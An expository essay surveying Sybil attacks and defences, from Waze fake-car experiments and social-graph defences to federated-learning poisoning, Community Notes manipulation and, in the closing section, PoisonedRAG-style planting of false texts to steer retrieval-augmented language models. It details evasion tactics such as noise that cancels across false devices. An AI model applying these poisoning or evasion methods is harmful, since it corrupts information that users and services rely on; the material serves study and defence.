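Suppose the map service sends every new phone a mathematical puzzle that takes the slowest real phone one second to solve. An attacker whose computer is a thousand times as powerful as that phone can solve a thousand puzzles in that second and register a thousand fake phones. Harder puzzles would shut out slow phones, but the attacker could still solve a thousand in the time the slowest phone needs for one.

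The service would also have to test every phone at the same moment. If it tests each one as it registers, the attacker can reuse the same computer for every new identity. Storage is a partial exception, because the service can give each phone unique data to keep and ask for excerpts later. For the test to work, though, the data has to fill most of the phone's storage.

Letting accepted phones vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. If the honest phones run their tests at different times, even one ordinary phone can show a different identity to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest phones and *q* = 50, it ends up with 20 identities.

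Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can rule out Sybil attacks in a large system. Some systems rely on one implicitly. A service that counts internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate them, and one that checks a key built into a device depends on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by an authority was the solution researchers cited most often. It adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that the authority issues each person only one identity.

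### What honest users pay

Most services settle for asking each user for something that is expensive to obtain many times over.

| Requirement | What an attacker needs | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | SIM cards or rented numbers | Excludes people without their own number and reveals the number to the service |
| Payment | Money for every identity | Puts off casual contributors, especially poorer ones |
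| Hardware attestation (a chip confirms that the phone is genuine and its software unmodified) | A real phone for every identity | Excludes some older or modified phones |
| Account age | Accounts opened in advance | Leaves new users with little influence |
| Proof of personhood (a credential that each human can get only once) | Credentials bought or borrowed from other people | Requires an identity check, a body scan or a meeting in person |

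Charging a fee can deter honest users more than attackers. At $10 per phone, a hundred fake phones cost $1,000, which an attacker may pay if a false traffic jam is worth $5,000 to them. An honest driver gains almost nothing from reporting a speed and may refuse to pay anything. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) warn in *SybilGuard* that requiring payment or sensitive information may scare away many potential users.

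They also point out that false identities can behave well at first and attack later. Ignoring accounts for their first 90 days therefore delays an attacker by 90 days, however many accounts are involved, because the attacker can open them all on the same day. Hardware attestation would stop simulated phones but not the 99 phones in Simon Weckert's handcart, because they were real. Proof of personhood is the only requirement in the table that could count him as one person, if he didn't borrow other people's credentials and the issuer was reliable.

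Attackers have obvious ways around simpler checks. *Ghost Riders*, a longer paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues on their Waze experiments, notes that attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs and can generate false device serial numbers. Small flaws in a phone's motion sensors can help identify it, but this method is much less accurate with around 100,000 phones. When Waze began requiring a code sent by text message, the researchers got past it with a temporary phone number.

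### Links to honest people

An attacker can create a thousand accounts in a day, but persuading a thousand people to trust those accounts takes much longer. SybilGuard exploits this difference by using a network in which each link joins two people who know and trust each other, such as relatives or colleagues. A link between an honest person and the attacker is called an attack edge. The attacker's accounts can reach the honest part of the network only through these edges, no matter how many accounts there are.

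An honest user accepts a stranger if a route through the network starting from the user crosses one starting from the stranger. In a network of a million people, each route is about 2,000 steps long. Two routes that each passed through 2,000 people picked at random would share about four people on average, and would share none only about 2 percent of the time.

At each honest person, the link by which a route arrives determines the link by which it leaves, so all the routes that enter through one attack edge follow a single path. They can differ only in how many steps they have left. Each person on the path accepts one identity for each possible number of remaining steps, so a route length of *w* limits the attacker to *w* false identities per attack edge.

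The honest user's own route must also stay out of the attacker's part of the network. If there are *g* attack edges and *n* honest users, the chance that a route from a random honest user crosses one is at most

$$\frac{g\,w}{n}$$

For a million users, 50 attack edges and 2,000 steps, that is 10 percent. Long routes are therefore a weakness, and *SybilLimit*, a later design by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, uses many short routes instead of one long one.

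| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per attack edge | Order √*n* log *n* | Order log *n* |
| The same for a million simulated users | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed to outnumber a million honest users | About 500 | About 100,000 |

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also proved that no design of this kind can limit false identities to fewer than a constant number per attack edge, so SybilLimit is within a factor of order log *n* of the best possible.

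### Two assumptions about the network

Both designs assume that the honest network is fast mixing, meaning that a random walk of order log *n* steps ends up almost anywhere, regardless of where it began. A network of communities with few links between them doesn't have this property. To an honest user in one community, the people in another would look much like a group of false accounts behind a few attack edges.

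Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested the assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Later measurements gave much longer mixing times than the designers had expected. *Keep your friends close* found that networks whose links reflect real acquaintance or intensive contact, such as co-authorship, mixed more slowly than those whose links mean less, such as Facebook friendships.

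The designs also assume that attack edges are scarce. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* examined 650,000 false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that they did not form tight-knit communities. According to *Social Turing Tests* (2012), such accounts rarely linked to each other and tried to join communities of real users. The same paper cites early studies in which Facebook users were careless about whose friend requests they accepted. If every false account has at least one honest friend, there are at least as many attack edges as false accounts, and a limit of ten accounts per edge excludes none of them.

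This evidence doesn't contradict the proofs, since SybilGuard's links were supposed to mean much more than an accepted friend request. But the operator has to choose between casual links, which mix quickly but are easy for attackers to obtain, and links based on real trust, which are harder to obtain but may mix too slowly for the guarantees to be useful. Alvisi and colleagues designed an improved algorithm in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, but still acknowledged a gap between the assumptions behind such defences and the attacks seen in practice.

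### A thousand simulated cars

A map service can tell which phones report being near each other, though it usually doesn't know who its users' friends are. Wang and colleagues based a defence on this reported proximity after measuring how much damage simulated phones could do to Waze.

Researchers simulating cars on Waze first used software that imitates a complete phone, but a laptop could run only ten copies at once. They then worked out how the app communicated with Waze's server and replaced each imitated phone with a short script. One server ran 1,000 of these virtual cars with 2 percent of its processing power. A similar script could register 1,000 accounts in a day.

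The researchers drove all 1,000 virtual cars at 15 mph on an empty Texas highway at night. A jam appeared on the map within five minutes and lasted the whole hour of the test. In a smaller test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, even though two fast ones passed every ten minutes. The researchers used remote roads and stopped if a real user came near.

With *N*<sub>s</sub> slow cars and *N*<sub>f</sub> fast ones, the speed that Waze displayed was close to

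$$\frac{S_{\text{maj}}\max(N_s,N_f)+S_{\text{avg}}\min(N_s,N_f)}{N_s+N_f}$$

where *S*<sub>maj</sub> is the speed of the larger group and *S*<sub>avg</sub> is the average over all the cars. This rule makes a majority especially valuable. If 99 honest phones report 50 km/h and 98 false ones report 5 km/h, the formula gives 39 km/h. Two more false phones bring it down to 16.

An attacker could also use the virtual cars to track people. Waze let users see others nearby, and a script could request this information for any place. Each request returned at most 20 users, but an attacker could find almost everyone in an area by sending repeated requests from many accounts. The researchers tracked one of their own virtual devices on two simulated trips and captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent in Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway. An attacker could recognise the same person on later trips by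 their account's creation time, which was precise to the second. Waze has since removed this identifier and reduced the location data that its app sends.

### Records of physical meetings

The proposed defence checks that phones have been near each other. When two phones seem to be close together, the server tells one of them to broadcast a random code as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and the other reports the code it receives. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, the exchange succeeded 98 percent of the time within 80 metres and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres.

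Over months, these meetings form a network like the one SybilGuard uses, but with links that require a real phone in a particular place. A few known Wi-Fi access points, such as those in hotels, serve as trusted starting points. The SybilRank algorithm takes short random walks from them and scores each account by how often the walks reach it, adjusted for its number of links. The walks seldom cross the few links between real and simulated phones, so simulated phones get low scores.

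Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false ones. They measured the chance that a random false account would score lower than a random honest one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. When the attacker used one real phone to meet honest users and linked all the false accounts to it, this chance stayed above 0.983, even after 50,000 meetings. Smaller groups of false accounts were harder to find. The chance was 0.90 for a group of 20 and 0.99 for a group of 100.

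The attacker's best response was to spread the meetings over many real phones. Bringing the figure down to 0.5 took at least 500 phones. To keep 3,000 false accounts in the network with a figure no higher than 0.75, the attacker needed 500 phones and 60,000 meetings. At $30 for a second-hand phone, the attacker would spend $15,000 before any driving, whereas scripts cost almost nothing.

This estimate assumes that each phone represents one account. The exchange as described doesn't seem to prevent a phone from passing the code it receives to hundreds of scripts, which could all claim to be in the same car park. The service would have to detect that these accounts always meet the same people at the same time. The test also used a mathematical model to generate the honest meetings, because the researchers had no suitable record of real journeys.

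Honest users would give up some privacy, since the service would hold a record of who had been near whom. Some would also look suspicious. In one test with 11,000 accounts, 1,000 of them false, the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring 10 percent. That was 1,100 accounts, so even a perfect ranking would have flagged 100 honest users. Wang and colleagues suggest giving such accounts less weight until they have met another user, but a driver on a quiet rural road may wait a long time for that.

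### Looking for too much similarity

Defenders can also detect false accounts from their data, because the accounts all work towards the same goal. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that gives less weight to devices whose updates resemble each other. FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of how many attackers there are.

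In one experiment, ten honest devices each held images of a different handwritten digit. Adding two false devices that labelled every 1 as a 7 made the shared model misread 96.2 percent of 1s as 7s. With one false device, the figure was 35.9 percent. Only one honest device held any 1s, so two false devices could outweigh it.

FoolsGold adds up all the updates that each device *i* has sent so far into a total *H*<sub>i</sub>, and compares the directions of these totals:

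$$s_{ij}=\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if two devices push the model in exactly the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Each device gets a provisional weight *α*<sub>i</sub> of 1 minus its highest similarity to any other device. FoolsGold scales these weights so that the largest is 1, then calculates

$$\ln\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right)+0.5$$

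and rounds anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1. If one device resembles no other, a device with a similarity of more than about 0.62 loses all its influence, and one below about 0.38 keeps all of it.

This last step matters because small weights add up. If 990 false devices each kept a weight of 1 percent, together they would count almost as much as ten honest ones. In a test with 990 false devices and ten honest ones, FoolsGold stopped the attack, but it failed without this step. Multi-Krum, which discards updates far from the others, failed once more than a third of the devices were false.

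FoolsGold performed worst against a single false device, because it has no copies to resemble. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method such as Multi-Krum, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time.

### How attackers add variation

Two false devices can disguise a shared update *a* by adding noise *z* to one copy and subtracting it from the other. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates together, so the model still moves by 2*a*. But the similarity between the two falls to

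$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

if the noise is unrelated to the direction of *a*. With as much noise as signal, the similarity is zero and the devices look independent.

Some parameters hardly affect the model's answers, such as those for the black corners of a digit image, and an attacker can add noise to them to disguise copies. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the most important parameters. In a test, the attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters and failed when it compared fewer than the top 10 percent. When it compared only the top 1 percent, honest devices began to look like copies and accuracy fell.

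A more patient attacker can calculate how similar the false devices have become and send harmful updates only while that similarity is low. In one test, an attacker who kept it below 0.01 needed at least ten false devices for each honest device with opposing data, compared with just over one against an undefended system. Even so, ten accounts with verified US phone numbers would cost about $2.60.

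### When honest users resemble each other

In one test on network traffic, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest device because its updates resembled the attacker's. FoolsGold includes a correction for such cases, and without it the error rate on the targeted data rose. In other tests, the researchers gave ten honest devices increasingly similar data. At every level of overlap, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to fewer than 1 percent of the targeted images, because random differences in training were enough to distinguish the honest devices from each other. But these tests used only ten honest devices, and a large service is likely to have many users with almost the same habits.

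Similarity is suspicious only where honest contributors have reason to differ, so the method would be useless on the hundred-phone road. The ninety-nine honest phones there all report about 50 km/h in free-flowing traffic, and their agreement is the best evidence the service has.

Comparing every device's update with every other's also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of devices, so a million devices would require about 500 billion. The server also has to see each update separately, which rules out encryption methods that reveal only the total.

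### Language models make variety cheap

Review sites and social networks can look for similar text in the same way. Copied wording used to be a useful clue because writing a hundred different reviews took time. A language model can write them in minutes, each with its own tone, mistakes and invented background. Most of the false claims that Graf and colleagues tested were still intact after such rewriting.

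Language models probably also make account age and social links weaker evidence. Keeping a hundred accounts active for months, or chatting with strangers until they accept a friend request, once took a lot of human work. A model can now do much of it, so attackers need less effort to build established accounts and attack edges.

Language models do not make physical resources cheaper. In the Cambridge price data from 2025, an account still needed a phone number, and generated text can't replace driving a phone past other cars. A review site could also compare what accounts claim instead of how they phrase it. That would group a hundred reworded copies of one complaint, but also a hundred honest customers who had found the same fault.

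## Requiring agreement between different kinds of source

A service that can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person can count kinds of source instead of accounts. It sorts sources into classes, each containing sources that one attacker could plausibly capture together. One class might contain every account less than three months old, since anyone can open hundreds of those in a day. Under a source diversity requirement, the service learns a claim only if at least *k* of its *m* classes support it.

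A thousand false accounts in the same class still provide the support of only one class. If *c*<sub>(1)</sub> is the cost of capturing the cheapest class, *c*<sub>(2)</sub> the cost of the next cheapest and so on, the attacker has to spend at least

$$C_k=c_{(1)}+c_{(2)}+\dots+c_{(k)}$$

Once the attacker has captured a class, adding more identities to it gains nothing.

The theory of learning from many sources counts every source separately, and FoolsGold looks for copies in data that have already arrived. A source diversity requirement instead requires the operator to judge in advance which sources could have the same owner.

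### Five classes on one road

Suppose an attacker wants the map to show a jam in both directions on the road with 99 honest phones. The service puts accounts less than three months old in one class and divides older ones by network provider. Older accounts on phones travelling in the opposite direction form a fifth class. A class supports the claim if more than half of its phones report a jam, so the attacker needs 21 false phones in a class with 20 honest ones. For illustration, a new account costs $0.26, as in the US price data, and an older one costs $5.

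| Class | Honest phones | False phones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 20 | 21 | $5.46 |
| Older accounts, provider A | 34 | 35 | $175 |
| Older accounts, provider B | 25 | 26 | $130 |
| Older accounts, provider C | 10 | 11 | $55 |
| Older accounts, opposite direction | 10 | 11 | $55 |

If the service requires only one class, the attack costs $5.46, less than the $26 it took to control the median of all the phones. Requiring two classes raises the cost to about $60, three to $115 and all five to $420.

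Grouping sources by direction of travel helps against an attacker like Simon Weckert, who would need a second handcart moving the opposite way at the same time. Simulated phones can report any direction, so an attacker who uses them needs only the accounts.

An attacker can cheaply outvote the honest phones in a small class. At night, provider C might have only one honest phone on the road, and two false ones would outvote it for $10. The service could require a minimum number of phones in each class, but a quiet road might then have too few qualifying classes for the service to learn anything.

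### How many classes to require

A higher *k* also makes the service miss more real events. In an illustrative case with five classes, suppose that each class notices a true event with probability 0.6, and that an attacker manages to capture each class with probability 0.1. If the classes are independent, the chance that at least *k* of them support a claim is

$$\sum_{s=k}^{5}\binom{5}{s}p^s(1-p)^{5-s}$$

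with *p* = 0.6 for true claims and *p* = 0.1 for false ones.

| Classes required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, independent classes | False claims accepted, one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 10% |

In the last column, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a weakness that exposes all five classes together, such as a flaw in the app that lets one script imitate any phone on any network. The attacker captures either every class or none, so the choice of *k* makes no difference to false claims.

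Real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each class still has a 10 percent chance of capture, but 2 percentage points of that come from a weakness common to all five. Requiring three classes to agree then lets through about 2.5 percent of false claims, and requiring all five lets through 2 percent. The stricter rule would reject most true claims while adding almost no protection.

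Adding independent classes lets the service accept more true claims and fewer false ones. With ten classes and a requirement that five agree, it would accept 83 percent of true claims and 0.16 percent of false ones. But splitting provider A's customers into two groups would not help if the same attacker could capture both.

### Choosing classes and estimating dependence

An operator can start by putting everything an attacker would get from one purchase or break-in into the same class. Two mobile brands that sell numbers from the same network may belong together, and so may accounts verified by the same supplier. For web pages, the natural class is the owner rather than the domain name, because one publisher can run dozens of sites.

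The service should also base classes on information that sources can't choose freely. If an app reports the name of its network provider, an attacker can enter any name. An address assigned by the network is harder to fake, although attackers can rent addresses too. Each source should count in only one class. Otherwise, a single false phone could help to capture several classes, and the cost formula would overstate the cost of an attack.

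Agreement between two classes doesn't prove that they depend on each other, since honest phones agree when they are in the same traffic. Errors are more informative. If classes A and B are wrong with probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and wrong together with probability *p*<sub>AB</sub>, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{p_{AB}-p_Ap_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

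Suppose two classes are checked against 1,000 past readings from a roadside sensor, and each wrongly indicated a jam 50 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at the same time about 2.5 times. If both were wrong together 20 times, the correlation between their errors is 0.37. Even small correlations matter. In the example where 2 points of the risk were common to all classes, the correlation between any two captures was only about 0.18.

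Past errors mostly come from accidents, such as poor satellite reception in a tunnel, so they may reveal nothing about a weakness that no one has exploited yet. The operator therefore also needs to check which suppliers and software the classes of source have in common. Staff could also test whether a single method can compromise two classes.

### Community Notes on X

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is probably the largest deployed system that requires agreement between different kinds of people. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

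X does not ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from past ratings, with a model that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe as follows. The predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful and *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generously this user rates. The viewpoint factors *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> place the user and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If both factors have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's own score, which X normally requires to exceed 0.40.

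Fitting the model sets all these values to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors. The model therefore tends to attribute one-sided support to viewpoint rather than to a high score.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose all raters have a factor of either −0.5 or +0.5 and would give an average note 0.34. For a note with an average number of ratings, holding the raters' own values fixed, the model gives:

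| Ratings | Note's score | Size of note's viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0.57 | 0 |
| Only one side rates, and all say "helpful" | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The score in the second row can't rise above about 0.29, however many more people from the same side join in. Truong and colleagues add that X also requires a note's viewpoint factor to be between -0.5 and 0.5, which would rule out the second and third notes anyway.

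In data up to January 2025, users rated notes helpful about 60 percent of the time, but only 7.9 percent of the 1.85 million notes had reached Helpful status, and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings.

### False accounts that seem to disagree

This system classifies raters by their behaviour, which an attacker can imitate. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 false accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as someone with a particular viewpoint would. The model assigned these accounts positions across most of the usual range of opinion. If such accounts then all support the same note, it appears to have the support of people with opposing views.

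The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0 percent of the notes that scored below the median if the false accounts had only the range of viewpoints achieved in the simulation, and for 10.7 percent if they covered the full range. No note with a score below −0.05, the level at which X rates notes as unhelpful, needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

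X requires raters to verify a number from a trusted phone company, so ten accounts would cost about $30 a month. Casting the votes would add about 50 cents. An attacker can make an account for either side at the same low price, so requiring votes from both sides hardly raises the total cost.

Oddly, a negative rating can also raise a note's score in this model. With the raters' values held fixed, the model fits a straight line to their ratings, and the note's score is the height of that line at the centre of the viewpoint scale. If all the raters so far are on the left and approve of the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone further left can tilt the line so that it is higher at the centre.

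Selvam and colleagues tested a fixed set of ratings, but a bad note that appears in public also attracts honest raters, who may reverse the result. As further safeguards, X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement adds little difficulty for an attacker who already has accounts on both sides.

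A newer safeguard limits an attacker's ability to choose which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the overall score, the note stays hidden. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1 percent of users for each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, which helps explain how the safeguard reached the live system before the paper came out.

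### Blocking a note by withholding agreement

An attacker can also exploit the agreement requirement to keep good notes hidden. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on a simulation with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes deserved to appear. Some raters deliberately marked down good notes with one political slant. When these raters made up about 20 percent of the total, every good note with that slant stayed hidden, while other notes were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or rated mostly their own side's notes, 5 percent could be nearly enough.

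X removes raters whose judgements match the final result less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter worked well when bad raters were rare. In a separate test of raters who marked down good notes of every kind, the filter failed once these raters reached about 12 percent, because they then influenced the final result enough to look accurate.

X had 1.15 million raters in mid-2025. Five percent would be about 58,000 accounts, which would cost about $173,000 a month at $3 each. Targeting one note should take far fewer accounts, since notes received 71 ratings on average. The simulations included only the core model and this filter, not X's other safeguards, and they relied on the model's assumptions about how people rate notes.

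Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached Helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status after about 24 hours. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subscribers' ratings caused the change. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 other such requests from this channel and another.

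No such campaign is needed if one side refuses to accept a fact. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870, but an automated feed had published the other candidates' votes 60 seconds before his. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that users submitted more than 50 notes about the rumour and X published none, although the notes had plenty of ratings.

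### How much good information arrives late or never

Even without bad raters, the algorithm hid more than 40 percent of good notes in most of Truong and colleagues' simulations. It hid only 1.3 percent when every rater judged every note and opinions were not polarised. The two tests also differed in other settings, but sparse ratings probably explain much of the gap.

False posts spread less once notes appear on them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* estimates that notes reduce later reposts by 61 percent, while *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates a 46 percent reduction for a few months in 2023. The first study also found that half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours on average, but the median note appeared after 18.1 hours.

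The search for agreement causes only part of this delay. For the 30,000 health notes in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a median of 10.4 hours passed before anyone wrote a note, and rating took another 7.2 hours. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), X notifies people who interacted with a post if it later receives a note, and Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that they would also get a direct message.

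It is also hard to tell why so many posts never get a note. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, examined 189 posts with false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found notes on only 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). This count does not separate posts whose notes failed to win agreement from posts for which nobody wrote a good note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) points out that contributors concentrate on a small share of notes, so many others may get too few ratings or ratings from people who are too alike.

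Other companies are adopting the model despite these problems. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta uses a version in the US and began testing it in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, though Meta's Oversight Board does not consider the model an adequate replacement for professional fact-checking.

### Checking a website from several places

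A stricter version of the rule protects web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Before a certificate authority issues one, it checks that the applicant controls the domain. It may ask the applicant to put a random code on the site, which the authority then downloads. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can make it download the code from a false server.

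Such diversions often affect only part of the internet, so the authority can repeat the check from elsewhere. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) reports that adding one vantage point raised the chance of catching a local diversion from 61 to 84 percent. Two fully independent vantage points would have a chance of about 85 percent, so these two probably shared few weaknesses.

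The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made these checks compulsory in *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), with no votes against. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required an authority to use at least four remote vantage points since 15 June 2026, and will require at least five from 15 December. At most one of these may fail to confirm the result from the authority's main location.

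The rules are also meant to keep the vantage points independent. They must be at least 500 km apart, and those that confirm the result must cover at least two of the regions served by the internet's address registries. They may not share a cache of domain-name lookups, because an attacker who corrupted that cache could give them all false results at once. However, the rules do not require different companies to run the vantage points, and a diversion that affects the whole internet would still produce a false result at every one.

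Requiring agreement rarely blocks honest applicants, because a working website normally looks the same from everywhere. If each of four remote vantage points succeeds 99 percent of the time, at least three will succeed 99.94 percent of the time, and the authority can retry immediately after a failure. On Community Notes, people on different sides often disagree even about true statements, so a similar rule rejects far more good information.

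These checks verify a fact about one domain at one moment. They don't train a model, so their success is only indirect evidence that a similar rule would work for training data. Community Notes is closer to a system that learns from live data, since it keeps refitting its rating model, but its purpose is to decide whether to show a particular note.

### What honest users lose

A diversity requirement discards true observations that few kinds of source can make. A burst pipe on a back street, for example, might be visible only to the two drivers who pass it. If each of five classes has a 20 percent chance of noticing an event, a system that requires agreement from three classes will accept it about 6 percent of the time.

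Some groups may never have enough different kinds of source to meet the requirement. If most people in a village use the same provider, the service will rarely learn about their roads, even if their reports are honest. Community Notes has a related problem because it places everyone on one scale. A disagreement between age groups or ethnic groups may not match that scale, so a note can win support from both ends of it without any support from the people it concerns. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more scales might make the model treat differences in humour or writing style as meaningful divisions.

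New contributors may also have to wait. Meta notifies people who sign up for its *Community Notes* when they can contribute. In traffic reporting, a new driver's report counts only as part of the class of sources that is easiest for an attacker to capture, even if that driver is the first to reach an accident.

A high threshold also makes it cheaper to suppress the truth. If every class would otherwise support a true claim, an attacker has to silence *m* − *k* + 1 of them to stop the service learning it. In the road example, where it costs the same to silence a class as to make it support a false claim, the minimum costs are:

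| Classes required | Cost of a false claim | Cost of blocking a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.46 | $420 |
| 2 | $60 | $245 |
| 3 | $115 | $115 |
| 4 | $245 | $60 |
| 5 | $420 | $5.46 |

If all five classes of source must agree, an attacker can block any event by silencing the class that is easiest to compromise. Requiring three balances the effort needed to forge an event against the effort needed to block one, but silencing even one class still does harm because honest classes also miss events. If each class independently notices 60 percent of true events, silencing one of the five reduces the chance that a true event is accepted from 68 to 48 percent.

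### Weights and lower thresholds

A service can replace the fixed threshold with weights. In the illustrative case with independent classes, each class that supports a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Each class that could have noticed the event but didn't report it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Two supporting classes and three silent ones raise the odds about threefold, while three supporting classes and two silent ones raise them about 43-fold.

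Weights allow the service to treat a class with no phones on the road as missing instead of silent. If two classes support the claim, one is silent and two are missing, the odds rise 16-fold, compared with threefold if the missing classes were counted as silent. This helps on quiet roads and for groups that use few providers, but it also gives an attacker a reason to choose times when most classes are missing.

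The service can estimate how reliable each source is and weight it accordingly. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) does this for raters. In a test on real data, the researchers altered the ratings of up to 100,000 of 172,780 active raters, so that some voted by ideology, some voted at random and the rest always voted "helpful". Throughout the test, a random altered rater had a more than 95 percent chance of receiving a lower quality estimate than a random honest one. But the altered raters did not coordinate, and accounts that behave well until they attack one note would be harder to recognise.

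The number of source classes that must support a claim can also depend on what the service will do with it. Two might be enough to colour a road amber for a few minutes, but the service might require three to divert thousands of drivers and four to change the road's long-term speed profile. If minor updates need less support, the service must also limit their combined effect, because a patient attacker could otherwise make a large change through many small ones.

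## False documents in retrieval systems and agent memory

Many AI systems take in new information without retraining. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search program fetches. Web-searching assistants do the same with live pages, and some agents save notes that they read in later sessions. A false page can affect answers as soon as the system can find it, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run. The effect ends when the operator removes the page, unless the system has copied its contents elsewhere.

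### Five texts among millions

Suppose a driver asks a travel assistant whether a mountain road is open. The assistant's retriever turns the question *Q* and every text *T* in its collection into embeddings, and scores how similar they are:

$$s(Q,T)=\text{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

The retriever fetches the *k* texts with the highest scores, often five or ten, and the model reads only those. Five false texts are a negligible share of a collection of millions, but they could be all the model reads about the road.

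Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested this on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five false texts per question. The attacker could not see the collection or query the model. When Google's PaLM 2 answered each question using five retrieved texts, it gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in the three collections. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack worked at least 94 percent of the time.

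A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must fetch it for the question, and the text must lead the model to the false answer. The results for the smallest collection show what happens when the planted texts are designed for only one of these:

| Planted texts | Planted share of the five texts retrieved | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question but contain no false claim | 100% | 3% |
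| Make the false claim but are not adapted to the question | 48% | 69% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% |

Success fell when the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This would explain the 69 percent in the second row, since some honest texts on a subject don't answer the question.

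However, "only" seems too strong. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models with one false passage among ten retrieved ones. The models gave the false answer to 37 and 38 percent of general questions, and to 80 and 76 percent of questions about current events. A model may have learned less about recent events and so depend more on what it retrieves.

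Simple defences did little against PoisonedRAG. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each false text was worded differently. Rephrasing the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on the smallest collection from 97 to 87 percent. Zou and colleagues also tried to detect the false texts by their perplexity, but a language model had written the false claims, so they read like ordinary prose.

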